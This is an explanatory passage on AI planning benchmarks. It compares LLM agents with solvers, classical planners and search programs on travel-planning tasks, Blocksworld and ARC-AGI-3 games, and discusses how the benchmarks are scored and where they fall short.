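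To set the weights, the researchers had 203 travel experts compare 1,468 pairs of plans, with three experts judging each pair. The final score follows expert taste only loosely, favouring the same plan as the majority of experts 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The experts agreed with one another in 72% of comparisons, where they also had the option of rejecting both plans.

The table gives some of the results. The "both gates" columns multiply the two pass rates that Qu and colleagues report.

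| System | TripScore-M, format | TripScore-M, both gates | TripScore-F, format | TripScore-F, both gates | TripScore-F, reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 alone | 82.18% | 75.6% | 89.35% | 70.4% | 1.81 |
| GPT-5.4 with LLM-Modulo | 93.82% | 85.5% | 94.95% | 82.1% | 3.13 |
| Qwen3-14B, trained on the task | 84.91% | 80.3% | 90.27% | 70.9% | 2.20 |
| TTG with GPT-5.4 | 37.10% | 36.9% | 12.78% | 12.8% | −2.17 |
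| ChinaTravel's neuro-symbolic system with GPT-5.4 | 57.96% | 57.2% | 1.82% | 1.8% | −2.89 |

With LLM-Modulo, in which programs check the LLM's plans and report errors, GPT-5.4 already scores near the maximum on format. It has more room to improve on the commonsense gate, since about 18% of its free-form plans fail at least one of the two gates. LLM-Modulo's checks come from the benchmark's rules, as they did on TravelPlanner.

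### Three requests that the solvers got wrong

ChinaTravel's system produced an acceptable plan for only about four of the 219 free-form requests. Qu and colleagues explain that solver-based systems turn ambiguous wishes into hard constraints that no plan can meet. They give three examples:

- A visitor to Beijing had a meeting all day and wanted to rest on Thursday. The LLM wrote constraints that required visits to attractions called "Meeting" and "Rest". The data contained neither, so the search found no plan.
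- Another traveller asked for hotels in Jiuzhaigou, a scenic area in China. The LLM required a hotel whose full name was "Jiuzhaigou", which ruled out the InterContinental Resort Jiuzhaigou Paradise.
- A third wanted to spend the night on a train. The LLM accepted only trains that left after 23:00 or arrived before 06:00, so a train from 8 p.m. to 8 a.m. didn't count.

Each of these wishes is clear enough to write as a formal constraint. The first traveller needs two days without sightseeing, the second needs a hotel in Jiuzhaigou, and the third needs a train that leaves on one day and arrives on the next. The LLM wrote the wrong constraints, and the search program followed them.

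A more capable LLM didn't help. The same system passed the format gate on 2.73% of requests with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and on 1.82% with GPT-5.4, a difference of about two requests. GPT-5.4 must have understood most of the requests, since it did well when it planned by itself. The problem is probably the translation step, which Qu and colleagues had to adapt from ChinaTravel. They built a set of 32 functions for writing constraints and removed those for restaurants and party size, which their data doesn't cover. They don't report a test with oracle translation, so the 1.82% result is weak evidence of how well a solver would plan from correct constraints. When the solver-based systems produced a plan that passed the format gate, it nearly always passed the commonsense gate too.

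A much simpler program could also score well under these rules. Neither gate checks whether the plan follows the user's wishes, which affect only the preference score. A program could read the destinations and dates, ignore everything else, and plan a sensible sightseeing trip. If it passed both gates every time, it would average at least 2 points, more than GPT-5.4's 1.81 when working alone. Its itinerary would be useless to the visitor with the all-day meeting but would still score higher than GPT-5.4's average plan. This is an inference from the formula, since Qu and colleagues didn't test such a program.

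A system has to satisfy the user to approach the maximum score of 4.4, and on TripScore-F an LLM, Gemini-3-flash, judges whether it has. When the researchers removed this judgement from the score, the new ranking of systems had almost no correlation with the original (0.01, where 1 means the same order). This part of the benchmark resists solvers because no fixed rule defines a good answer, but it also makes the ranking depend largely on one model's opinion.

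There is some evidence that the rule-based part matters to users too. Qu and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B using only the rules as the reward, then compared it with the commercial model their app had been using. Users accepted 16.1% of the trained model's plans and 7.35% of the commercial model's.

An LLM agent could also write its own solver. The researchers gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, 50 TripScore-M queries and told it that it could write programs to help. It wrote useful code for seven of them. For 42, it wrote no code or only trivial code, such as a command to print text. Its plans passed the format gate 84% of the time, compared with 96% when the same model simply wrote a plan. The experiment doesn't show how well a good program would have done.

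### When one booking fixes the rest of the day

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *WorldTravel* that earlier travel benchmarks have loosely connected constraints, which a planner can satisfy one at a time. This understates the difficulty of TravelPlanner, where the greedy search passed no queries. WorldTravel's 150 tasks, set in Berlin, Vienna, Rome, Barcelona and Florence, each have 10 to 23 constraints.

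The hard constraints all concern time. A visit must begin at a bookable time, fall within the permitted hours and last long enough. Each activity must also leave time to reach the next:

next start ≥ previous end + travel time + arrival buffer

The soft constraints concern the exact cost and the choice of hotel, and they don't affect whether a plan counts as feasible.

In one task, a family of four wants to visit three sights in Berlin, with lunch and dinner at named restaurants. In the reference solution, they visit the DDR Museum at 10:00 for at least two hours, the Berlin Story Bunker at 14:00 for at least four, and the cathedral at 18:30 for at least two. They must arrive at each sight 15 minutes early. The one-hour lunch and the journeys before and after it therefore have to fit between 12:00 and 13:45, and the journey from the bunker to the cathedral has to fit between 18:00 and 18:15.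 Dinner must be after 20:30.

Agents get the information from more than 2,000 mock webpages, either as text or as screenshots. The best agent, GPT-5.2, produced feasible plans for 32.67% of tasks from text and 19.33% from screenshots. Five people with graduate-level education reached 77.86% on a sample of 30 tasks.

Feasibility fell sharply as the number of hard constraints rose. These are the results from text:

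| Hard constraints | Average across models | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 6–7 | 36.3% | Over 40% |
| 8–9 | 18.3% | Over 40% |
| 10–11 | 3.4% | 13.5% |
| 12 or more | 3.1% | – |

Some decline is inevitable as constraints are added, as on TravelPlanner's hard queries. If a model had an independent 86% chance of meeting each constraint, its feasibility rate would be about 38% with six or seven constraints and 20% with 10 or 11. The actual fall is much steeper, and Wang and colleagues conclude that current models reach a limit at around 10 constraints.

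Another of their experiments makes that limit less clear. They selected the 30 tasks with the most tightly connected schedules, each with five fixed entry times. GPT-5.2 produced feasible plans for 36.67% of them, slightly above its rate on the whole benchmark. One would expect such tasks to have many hard constraints and so very low scores, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The number of constraints may be a poor measure of how hard a schedule is, or the tasks with 10 or more constraints may be difficult for some other reason.

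### Would a solver manage WorldTravel?

Wang and colleagues describe many of the jobs people give to agents as "Operations Research (OR) problems in disguise". Operations research is the field that developed many of the solvers used for scheduling. The paper cites Hao and colleagues' SMT system but reports no results for it or any other solver.

In one experiment, the researchers gave the models nearly everything a solver would need for the 30 tightly connected tasks: all the bookable times, opening hours, visit lengths, travel times and arrival buffers, in a structured form. GPT-5.2's score stayed at 36.67%. GPT-5.1 rose from 13.33% to 16.67%, and Doubao-1.8-Pro, a ByteDance model, fell from 13.33% to 3.33%. Finding the data was therefore not the main obstacle on these tasks.

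A solver with the same data should have little difficulty. The Berlin task involves five activities, so even with 20 possible start times for each, there would be 20⁵, or 3.2 million, combinations, which a computer could check in seconds. The connections between activities that make the task hard for an LLM also shorten a solver's search. If the bunker visit begins at 14:00 and lasts four hours, the solver can immediately discard every schedule with a cathedral visit before 18:15.

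The databases are also small, with five to ten attractions, five restaurants and five or six hotels per city. ChinaTravel has about 1,200 places per city, which is why TTG failed on it.

A solver would still need an LLM to interpret requests and screenshots. The agent has to infer from the Berlin family's interest in history that they want a long visit to the bunker. It has to identify a church in Vienna from a description of its spire and Gothic nave, and distinguish available entry times from greyed-out ones in screenshots. A system that combined an LLM with a solver could fail at any of these steps, and GPT-5.2's lower score from screenshots suggests that the last one is a real problem. But the drop in performance beyond 10 constraints occurs when scheduling from text, where a solver is strongest.

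The scoring could also reject a valid schedule. For the Berlin task, the checks require the entry times in the reference solution. Wang and colleagues blocked other times on the webpages so that tightly connected tasks would have only one valid schedule. If they missed an alternative, a solver could return it and fail. They could have used a solver to look for alternatives, since it can list every valid schedule, but they relied on people to write the solutions, solve the tasks independently and review the answers.

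### TREK's nine checks

*TREK* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has more exact scoring than TripScore or WorldTravel. Fixed rules score all 800 tasks, with no LLM judge. The researchers used code to generate 212,530 flights, hotels, attractions and rental cars in 375 cities, and to fill request templates with details from that data.

A third of the tasks (267) are impossible. Equal numbers of them name a place or type of car that doesn't exist, require a route with no direct flight, or set a budget that is too low. The agent has to refuse and give the right reason. In one example, a traveller wants to fly from Addis Ababa to Fort-de-France, but the database has no flight connecting them.

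A plan for a solvable task can fail on any of the nine dimensions. The table shows how often the two best models fell short on each, as a share of the tasks to which that dimension applies.

| Dimension | What the agent must do | GPT-5.6 | Kimi-K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit requests | Include everything the traveller asked for, and plan every day | 12.8% | 19.3% |
| Implicit needs | Book places with facilities suited to the type of traveller | 53.7% | 73.1% |
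| Single-city coverage | Go to the requested city | 0.4% | 3.2% |
| Multi-city coverage | Go to all the requested cities | 9.6% | 9.9% |
| Budget | Stay within the budget | 5.3% | 8.3% |
| Real entities | Use only flights, hotels, attractions and cars in the database | 5.1% | 7.1% |
| Opening hours | Visit attractions when they are open, for long enough | 5.4% | 16.9% |
| Travel time | Leave enough time between events on the same day | 13.3% | 50.7% |
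| Impossible trips | Refuse impossible requests for the right reason, and no others | 4.4% | 6.5% |

The task-perfect rate is the share of tasks on which the agent gets full marks in every dimension that applies. On the 533 solvable tasks, GPT-5.6 scored 46.2%, Kimi-K2.5 came second with 17.1%, and the median of the 15 agents was 6.6%. Amazon's Nova-Pro scored zero. Refusing impossible tasks was much easier, and GPT-5.6 handled 97.0% of them correctly. The researchers didn't test Claude models, which were unavailable in their location, and newer models from other companies may do better.

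Implicit needs were one of the two most common failures for every agent. The name is a little misleading, because the request states the type of traveller, in phrases such as "with pets" or "business travelers". What it leaves out is the list of facilities that this type requires. TREK has 13 types, and a fixed table gives the acceptable facilities for each:

| Type of traveller | Hotel | Attraction |
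|---|---|---|
| Elderly travellers | Elevators, grab bars, medical contacts or dietary breakfast options | Wheelchair rental or rest areas |
| Business travellers | High-speed Wi-Fi, a business center, meeting rooms, laundry or printing | High-speed Wi-Fi |
| Photography | Scenic rooms, sunrise calls or photography packages | Photo spots, guided photo tours or charging stations |

One matching facility is usually enough, but the plan needs a match for every type of traveller in every city. An agent that books a businesswoman into a hotel with fast Wi-Fi and meeting rooms still loses marks if none of the attractions in that city has fast Wi-Fi. The agents' instructions say the traveller's type matters but don't include the table.

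Qi and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the facility lists themselves. The surveys they cite show that these kinds of travellers exist and have certain broad concerns, but not that they want these particular facilities. Some of GPT-5.6's failures may therefore be sensible plans that don't match the table. Others are probably careless, because the agent could have used the facilities listed in the search results to find suitable places.

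### A script that holds the table

TravelPlanner's weakness was that its requests came from a short list of fields and its plans had to pass a fixed list of checks. TREK shares both features. All 15 systems that Qi and colleagues tested are LLM agents, and neither the main results nor the appendices include a solver or a script. The estimate below is therefore an inference from TREK's design.

A programmer could write a script containing the facility table and the other scoring rules, all of which the researchers have published. The script would first have to read the request. Simple text matching might be enough for this, since the requests come from templates and use 13 fixed phrases for the types of traveller. An LLM could handle any wording that the script missed.

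Next, the script would check whether the trip was possible. It could look up each named place and each required flight, then check whether the cheapest valid plan exceeded the budget. The evaluator already determines why a trip is impossible in this order, without an LLM.

The planning would also be fairly simple, since an average city has about 105 hotels and 149 attractions. The script could remove hotels without the required facilities and sort the rest by price. Sorting by price would help because about half of the solvable tasks have a budget only 2% to 10% above the cost of the cheapest valid plan. TREK's generator already calculates that cost with a program, so the benchmark contains part of a solver.

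Timing follows a formula too. For two places d kilometres apart, the minimum gap in minutes is the smaller of these:

by land: max(45, 15 + d)

by air: 180 + 60d / 700

A museum 10 km from the hotel needs a gap of 45 minutes, and one 40 km away needs 55. Agents could get the exact figure from a free tool, but Qwen3-Next used the tool on 95.6% of tasks and still failed the travel-time check on 93.8% of those where the check applied. A script would reject any schedule with too short a gap.

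Qi and colleagues supply a reference plan that scores a perfect 1.0 for every solvable task, and a correct refusal for every impossible one. A panel of 15 people rated the plans' realism at 4.25 out of 5 on average. The researchers take the perfect scores as proof that any shortfall comes from the agent and not the scorer. Because these plans exist, a complete search with the right rules would find a perfect plan for all 533 solvable tasks. If the script read every request correctly, it should score close to 100%, compared with GPT-5.6's 46.2%.

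The paper does not report rerunning GPT-5.6 with the facility table, a smaller experiment that would help to explain the model's score. If most of its failures on implicit needs disappeared, the main obstacle would have been not knowing what the scorer checked for. If they remained, the model would have trouble finding and booking suitable places even when it knew the requirements.

Qi and colleagues suggest a harder version in which the request only hints at the type of traveller. For instance, it might mention a grandmother who struggles with stairs, and the agent would have to infer that she needs an accessible room. Such requests would be harder for a script to interpret, but an LLM could identify the type of traveller and pass it to the script, which could still do all the planning.

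## Blocksworld: a test that solvers could always pass

Solvers could pass PlanBench from the start, whereas they solved TravelPlanner only after its release. PlanBench is an older benchmark from Arizona State University, and its best-known puzzle, Blocksworld, has been a standard exercise for classical planners since the 1970s. In *PlanBench*, Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022) built the test around such a planner to find out whether LLMs could plan too.

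### Four actions

Blocksworld has a table, some blocks and a hand that holds one block at a time. The hand can pick up a block from the table, put a block down on the table, unstack a block from another, or stack a block on another. A block must have nothing on top of it before the hand can take it or stack another block on it.

In one PlanBench instance, the red block is on the blue one and the yellow block is on the orange one. The goal is to have the orange block on the red one. The yellow block is in the way, so it has to move first:

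1. Unstack the yellow block from the orange block.
2. Put the yellow block down on the table.
3. Pick up the orange block.
4. Stack the orange block on the red block.

GPT-4 also took two unnecessary actions to move the red block onto the table before stacking the orange one on it. Its plan still counted as correct, because PlanBench's main task accepts any sequence that reaches the goal.

*Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) describes TravelPlanner as a scheduling test because it mostly involves allocating resources such as money. In a planning problem like Blocksworld, each action changes which actions are possible next. Planning problems are in general harder for computers than scheduling problems, but Blocksworld is an easy one. A program can put every block on the table and then build the goal stacks from the bottom up. This takes at most four actions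 per block and never fails, though the plan may be longer than necessary.

PlanBench's main set has 600 instances with three to five blocks, and their shortest plans take 2 to 16 actions. Five blocks can form only 501 arrangements of stacks, so a computer can check them all almost instantly. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) reports that Fast Downward, a general-purpose classical planner, solved all 600 on a personal computer in an average of 0.265 seconds each. The planner has no special knowledge of blocks and works only from a PDDL description of each problem.

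### The same puzzle in other words

An LLM has probably seen many Blocksworld problems in its training data, along with a great deal of ordinary text about stacking things. It might produce a correct plan by imitating these examples without working through the rules. To test for this, PlanBench includes a disguised version called Mystery Blocksworld, which replaces the words and keeps the logic. If yellow becomes object a, orange becomes object b and red becomes object c, the plan above looks like this:

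| Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|
| Unstack yellow from orange | Feast object a from object b |
| Put down yellow | Succumb object a |
| Pick up orange | Attack object b |
| Stack orange on red | Overcome object b from object c |

The goal is now that object b "craves" object c. The prompt gives all the rules in the new vocabulary, so it contains everything a system needs to work out a plan. Replacing the names consistently doesn't change Fast Downward's search, so the planner solves every disguised instance just as quickly.

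A model that scores lower on the disguised version may not be relying on recall, because words such as "feast" have meanings of their own that could mislead it. PlanBench therefore has another version that uses random strings, but these are harder to keep track of than "stack" and "table", and people would probably make more mistakes with them too. A high score is more informative, because a model can't solve the disguised puzzles by copying plans written in ordinary words unless it recognises the puzzles as Blocksworld.

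### From GPT-4 to o1-preview

In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023), GPT-3 solved six of the 600 ordinary Blocksworld instances and GPT-4 solved 206. People did substantially better. Having GPT-4 write out the state of the blocks after each action raised its score by only eight instances. GPT-3 solved only about 20% even after fine-tuning on a separate set of 1,000 instances and their plans.

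GPT-4 also did worse when given the problem in PDDL, the language planners use, solving 75 instances instead of 206. Its dependence on familiar wording was clearest on Mystery Blocksworld, where it solved 26.

| System | Year of test | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, with one worked example | 2023 | 34.3% | 4.3% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, no example | 2024 | 62.6% | 0.8% | – |
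| o1-preview, no example | 2024 | 97.8% | 52.8% | 37.3% |
| Fast Downward | 2024 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Unfamiliar vocabulary doesn't fully explain these results. When the researchers gave GPT-4 the key for translating Mystery Blocksworld back into ordinary words, it still solved only 10% of the problems.

OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview, released in September 2024, solved nearly all of the ordinary set and did far better than earlier models on both disguised versions. It scored 52.8% on the Mystery version and 37.3% on the version with random strings. The drop might mean that the published Mystery wording was in its training data, but the prompt format also changed, which could explain the difference.

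The researchers next tested o1-preview on 110 larger instances, with 6 to 20 blocks and plans of at least 20 actions. It solved only 23.6%, even with ordinary wording. The routine of putting every block on the table would have solved them all, so the model either didn't use it or couldn't carry it out reliably over that many actions.

The model was also poor at recognising impossible goals. It identified 27 of 100, and for another 54 it produced a full plan, which was necessarily wrong. On the random-string version, it declared 11.5% of the solvable instances impossible.

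Running o1-preview cost $42.12 per 100 instances, compared with $1.80 for GPT-4 and almost nothing for the planner Fast Downward. On ordinary instances, o1-preview took about 40 seconds each, roughly 150 times as long as Fast Downward.

### Frontier models against planners

By 2025, the problems in PlanBench's main set were too small to compare the best LLMs with planners, which already had perfect scores. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) generated 45 new, much larger tasks in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, including Blocksworld tasks with up to 477 blocks. They first published their results in November 2025 as *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models* and later added newer models.

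Each LLM had one attempt per task and couldn't use tools, so it couldn't write and run a planner. The classical planners had 30 minutes per task on one processor core. A separate program checked every LLM plan. The researchers also made a second version of each task, with all the names replaced by random strings.

| System | All tasks (360) | All tasks, names replaced | Blocksworld (45) | Blocksworld, names replaced |
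|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 34 | 31 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 21 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 19 | 3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical) | 234 | 234 | 29 | 29 |
| LAMA (classical) | 204 | 204 | 28 | 28 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 11 more tasks than Scorpion Maidu, a winner of the 2023 competition, but this lead is small and depends on the choice of domains. Gemini did much better at making and serving sandwiches (44 tasks to 23) and at collecting spanners to tighten nuts (45 to 30), both of which have repetitive plans. Scorpion Maidu did better at coordinating planetary rovers (31 to 16) and running a lift (45 to 36). Still, the results show that the best LLMs have caught up with strong general-purpose planners on problems of this kind, two years after GPT-4 couldn't reliably stack five blocks.

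Two other comparisons favour LLMs more strongly, but on problems that are especially hard for general planners. *SafeGen-LLM* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 solved all 48 Blocksworld tasks, while Fast Downward solved 13 of them within five minutes each. The researchers chose tasks that would be difficult for classical planners.

In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026) gave the planners one minute per task. One set of tasks required building a single stack from blocks buried in separate towers. LAMA began to fail or produce increasingly wasteful plans at about 25 goal blocks, while Gemini 3 Pro found some optimal plans with more than 100. A\*, a search method that guarantees the shortest plan if it finishes, solved none of the tasks in time.

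These tasks have a simple structure, however. Because no two goal blocks share a tower, a formula gives the length of the shortest plan:

shortest plan = 2 × (blocks on top of goal blocks) + 2 × (goal blocks − 1)

In one example with 50 blocks, the goal is to put block 3 on block 16. Seven blocks are stacked above block 3 and three above block 16, so the shortest plan moves 11 blocks at two actions each, for a total of 22 actions. A short program could clear each goal block in turn and write out the optimal plan for any task in the set.

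Bohnet and colleagues also give conflicting accounts of how good Gemini's plans were. They write that its successful plans in this set were always as short as possible, but they report that it solved about 58% of the tasks and only 21% optimally. When each tower held two goal blocks, it solved about the same percentage but only 10% optimally.

The classical planners in all three studies are at a disadvantage because they are general-purpose. Before searching, many of them list every possible action. With 477 blocks, there are more than 227,000 ways to put one block on another. A program written for Blocksworld would skip this step and use the table routine, which Corrêa and colleagues found Gemini often used too. Such a program should solve all 45 of their Blocksworld tasks, compared with 34 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. An LLM's advantage is that it can choose a suitable shortcut for a familiar puzzle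 without a programmer writing it in advance.

The best models now score about the same on PlanBench's ordinary instances, but their scores on the disguised (Mystery) ones still differed widely in 2026. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models*, published that June, reports scores on 600 Mystery instances of 82.0% for GLM-5, 60.5% for Claude 4.6 and 6.2% for GPT-5.2. The 6.2% is hard to reconcile with GPT-5.2's perfect score in *SafeGen-LLM*, or with o1-preview's 52.8% two years earlier. GPT-5.2 may have done little reasoning before it answered. None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better.

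### Do LLMs plan?

Subbarao Kambhampati, who leads the Arizona State group, has long argued that they don't. In a 2024 position paper, *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, his group argued that a system that spends the same time on every word can't be reasoning in a principled way, since hard problems need more work than easy ones. The group also cited the sharp drop in LLMs' scores on disguised puzzles as a sign that the models retrieve plans they have seen.

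The models could not check their own work either. In an experiment on graph colouring, where neighbouring points must have different colours, GPT-4 did worse when it criticised its own answers, because it sometimes rejected correct ones. The group therefore recommended LLM-Modulo, which pairs an LLM with outside checkers and later had modest results on TravelPlanner. It reached 82% on a subset of PlanBench's Blocksworld instances, well above what GPT-4 managed alone.

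Corrêa and colleagues think the evidence has changed, and write that the question of whether LLMs can plan "is settling". Their results refute the claim that LLMs can't produce valid plans by themselves. When names were replaced, GPT-4.1 failed every task, as expected if it relied on recall, but Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only 14 of its 245 successes overall.

Gemini's written reasoning showed that it often recognised four of the domains despite their new names, including Blocksworld, but never recognised the other four. Its total fell by only seven tasks in each group of four, so familiarity with particular puzzles can't explain most of its score.

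The Arizona State group now accepts that reasoning models score much higher, but disputes the explanation. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, point out that developers train these models on problems whose answers a program can check, and reinforce the attempts that reach correct answers. On this view, training builds some of the checker's work into the model. This may be how the models improved, but it doesn't show that they aren't planning. If a model has learned to find valid plans for new problems with unfamiliar names, it is doing what most people mean by planning.

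The group's other objection is that the text a model writes before answering may look like reasoning without leading logically to the answer. Bohnet and colleagues use such text as evidence that Gemini simulates the puzzle step by step. They found that it used about 47 reasoning tokens (pieces of text) for each action in the shortest plan, and that summaries of its reasoning listed the blocks it had to clear. But a model that only drafted its plan would also write more for longer plans, and the summaries aren't a full record of what Gemini wrote. The valid plans are much better evidence that the model can plan than the text is of how it plans.

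Tests of separate planning skills give the sceptics more support. ACPBench Hard asks questions such as which actions are possible in a given state, or whether a fact could ever become true. Kokel et al. (2026), in *ACPBench Hard*, report that, with a few exceptions, models scored below 65%. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, tested open models with up to 27 billion parameters on the benchmark's 1,040 questions. They found that two abilities explained the scores better than one, with the chance of a correct answer equal to the product of two probabilities. A model with a 90% chance of handling one part of a question and a 20% chance of handling the other would answer correctly only 18% of the time.

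Larger models and longer reasoning were better at working out which actions are possible and what they change, but hardly better at working out which states are reachable and what every successful plan must pass through. Frontier models are much larger than the ones in this study and may not have this weakness.

Kambhampati's advice to pair LLMs with checkers or planners has held up better than his prediction about what LLMs could do alone. An LLM alone still can't offer the guarantees of a checker or a complete planner, however high its score. Pairing can also take much less compute. In the June 2026 study, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that translated Mystery instances for Fast Downward reached 87.3%, ahead of all the larger LLMs that planned directly.

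The disguise still affects a system that pairs an LLM with a planner, because the LLM has to read the problem. *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) tested a system in which GPT-4o translates problems for a planner. It solved 87% of ordinary Blocksworld problems but only 37% of Mystery ones. With a smaller model trained using feedback from the planner, the scores were 98% and 71%. Across four PlanBench domains, the system with the smaller model solved 70.8% of problems, but only 66.3% counted as both solved and faithful to the original request, because the planner sometimes found a valid plan for the wrong problem.

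## ARC-AGI-3: search programs that beat language models on the preview games

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small video games from the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs AI benchmarks and competitions. Fast Downward needs a description of the blocks and the actions, and Z3 needs the conditions of a trip, but these games come with no instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. In the first competition, in the summer of 2025, programs that mostly tried actions and recorded the results completed far more levels than any LLM agent, even though knowledge of games might be expected to help. LLMs took the lead in 2026, after the models had improved and the foundation had redesigned the games and the scoring.

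### Games without instructions

Each turn, the player sees a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells and chooses an action. Some games use four arrow keys, some let the player click on any of the 4,096 cells, and some use both. Nothing changes between turns, so quick reactions don't help. The only feedback comes when the player meets the hidden goal and moves up a level, or runs out of steps and has to restart the level.

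The foundation released three games as a preview in July 2025 and held back three more for the competition. In ls20, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025), the player moves around a map and transforms a symbol several times to match another. In vc33, the player changes the volumes of objects until they reach given heights. In ft09, as *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) explains, small patterned tiles show which neighbouring tiles must match a reference colour and which must differ from it.

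Each preview game has 8 to 10 levels, and later levels add new rules. Most people who tried the games beat them. In the first month, more than 1,200 people played over 3,900 games.

*Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) points out that a system pairing an LLM with a classical planner is given the possible actions and their effects, whereas an ARC-AGI-3 agent has to infer the effects and the objective from play. The agent therefore has to work out the task by experimenting, instead of extracting a few fields from a paragraph as on TravelPlanner.

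### The preview competition

The competition ran from 18 July to 19 August 2025. ARC Prize tested eight of the 12 entries on the private games, which have 25 levels in total. It ranked them by levels completed and also calculated an efficiency score. The efficiency score compares the number of actions the agent took on each completed level with the number a person needs, and gives uncompleted levels zero.

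| Entry | Method | Levels completed | Actions | Efficiency score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StochasticGoose | Small neural network that learns which actions change the screen | 18 | 255,964 | 12.58% |
| Blind Squirrel | Map of visited screens, with a small learned model | 13 | 109,108 | 6.71% |
| Explore It Till You Solve It | Map of visited screens, no learning | 12 | 278,158 | 3.64% |
| GuidedRandomAgent | Random play guided by rules | 11 | 39,881 | 2.24% |
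| Fluxonian | LLM with a domain-specific language | 5 | 11,890 | 8.04% |
| Play Zero Agent | Random play with an LLM | 5 | 7,226 | 4.37% |
| Tomas Engine | LLM; crashed often | 1 | 79 | 3.70% |

The top four entries use no language model. StochasticGoose, by Dries Smit of Tufa Labs, uses a four-layer convolutional network, a type of neural network often used for images. As it plays, the network learns to predict which actions will change the screen, and the program favours those actions. In the game vc33, it made nearly 350 clicks with no result before it learned which parts of the screen respond. The program finishes a level when one of the many actions it favours happens to complete it, since it doesn't try to work out the goal.

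Blind Squirrel, by Will Dick, records every screen it reaches and the action that led there. It drops actions that change nothing or lead in circles. When it completes a level, it works back through its records to label each screen with its distance from the finish, then trains a small network to prefer actions that make progress.

Ranked by efficiency score, Fluxonian, an LLM agent, would have come second, and Tomas Engine scored more for its one level than Explore It Till You Solve It did for twelve. Tomas Engine's 3.70% is what one level of a nine-level game earns at full human efficiency (one-ninth of a game, averaged over three games). The search programs therefore won by using extra actions to complete more levels, and whether that counts as beating the LLMs depends on whether extra actions matter.

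### A search program that never repeats a test

The third-placed entry is the simplest to explain in full because it involves no training. Rudakov, Shock and Cowley (2025), in *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks*, describe how it plays:

1. It divides the screen into single-coloured patches. In click games it treats each patch as one possible action, which leaves far fewer than 4,096 choices.
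2. It hides what looks like the status bar. The bar counts down the remaining steps, so without this precaution every screen would look new.
3. It sorts the patches into five priority groups by size, shape and colour, with likely buttons first and the status bar last.
4. It converts the rest of the screen into a short code and checks whether it has seen that code before.
5. If the current screen has an untested action in the top priority group, the program picks one at random, takes it and records which screen follows.
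6. If not, it takes the shortest known route to a screen that has one.
7. When it can't reach any more untested actions in that group, it adds the next group.

Suppose a level opens on screen A, which has a red button and a blue one. The program clicks red and reaches screen B. It clicks red again, which leads back to A, and then clicks blue, which does nothing. It has now tested both buttons on A but not blue on B. It has recorded that red leads from A to B, so it clicks red to return to B and then clicks blue. A random player might click blue on A dozens of times before trying it on B.

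This method relies on the games being deterministic, meaning that the same action on the same screen always has the same result. It also assumes that the screen shows everything that matters. If a game involved hidden information or chance, the program's records would be unreliable.

In five eight-hour runs, the graph explorer completed a median of 16 of the 25 private levels and 14 of the 27 public ones, 30 of 52 in total. It had completed only 12 private levels in the competition because a bug kept it from marking level-resetting actions as tested, so it could repeat the same action again and again.

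The results varied greatly between games. The program completed all nine levels of the private game as66 in every run, with a median of at most 3,400 actions for any level. In ls20, it needed 124 actions for the first level and about 3,200 for the second, and never completed the third. In that level, the key varies in colour as well as shape, which multiplies the number of situations to explore. If a map has 100 positions and the key has four possible shapes, there are 400 combinations, and four possible colours raise this to 1,600. A person who understands what the key is for can ignore most of these combinations.

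### A fairer comparison with an LLM

Speed gave the search programs a large advantage in the competition. The limit of eight hours and ten actions per second allowed up to 96,000 actions per game, but Fluxonian took only about 4,000 because it had to wait for GPT-4.1 before each action. Rudakov and colleagues therefore ran the other methods with a limit of 4,000 actions per game.

| Method | Private levels (of 25) | Public levels (of 27) |
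|---|---|---|
| Random play | 6 | 3 |
| Fluxonian (GPT-4.1 writing Python) | 5 | – |
| Graph explorer | 10 | 9 |

The LLM agent finished one level behind random play. That difference is too small to mean much, since Fluxonian's result comes from a single run and the others are medians of five. Still, any understanding GPT-4.1 had of the games did not visibly help it. The model was also weak for an LLM, even in 2025. It was the one that solved none of Corrêa and colleagues' planning tasks when they replaced the names.

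The graph explorer's lead is clearer, but seven of the ten private levels it completed are from one game, as66. With only three private games, a single game that suits search can decide the ranking.

### Brute force on the first ARC benchmark

ARC Prize concluded that some preview games were "too friendly to random search" and that a program could complete a few of them without reasoning. The foundation's first benchmark, ARC-AGI-1, had a similar history. François Chollet designed its puzzles, published in 2019, to resist systems that rely on memorised answers. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second.

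In 2020, 913 teams entered a competition on these puzzles. The winning program solved about 20% of the private test set, according to the foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). It used brute force, searching a library of hand-written grid operations for combinations that fitted the examples. This method dominated for the next three years.

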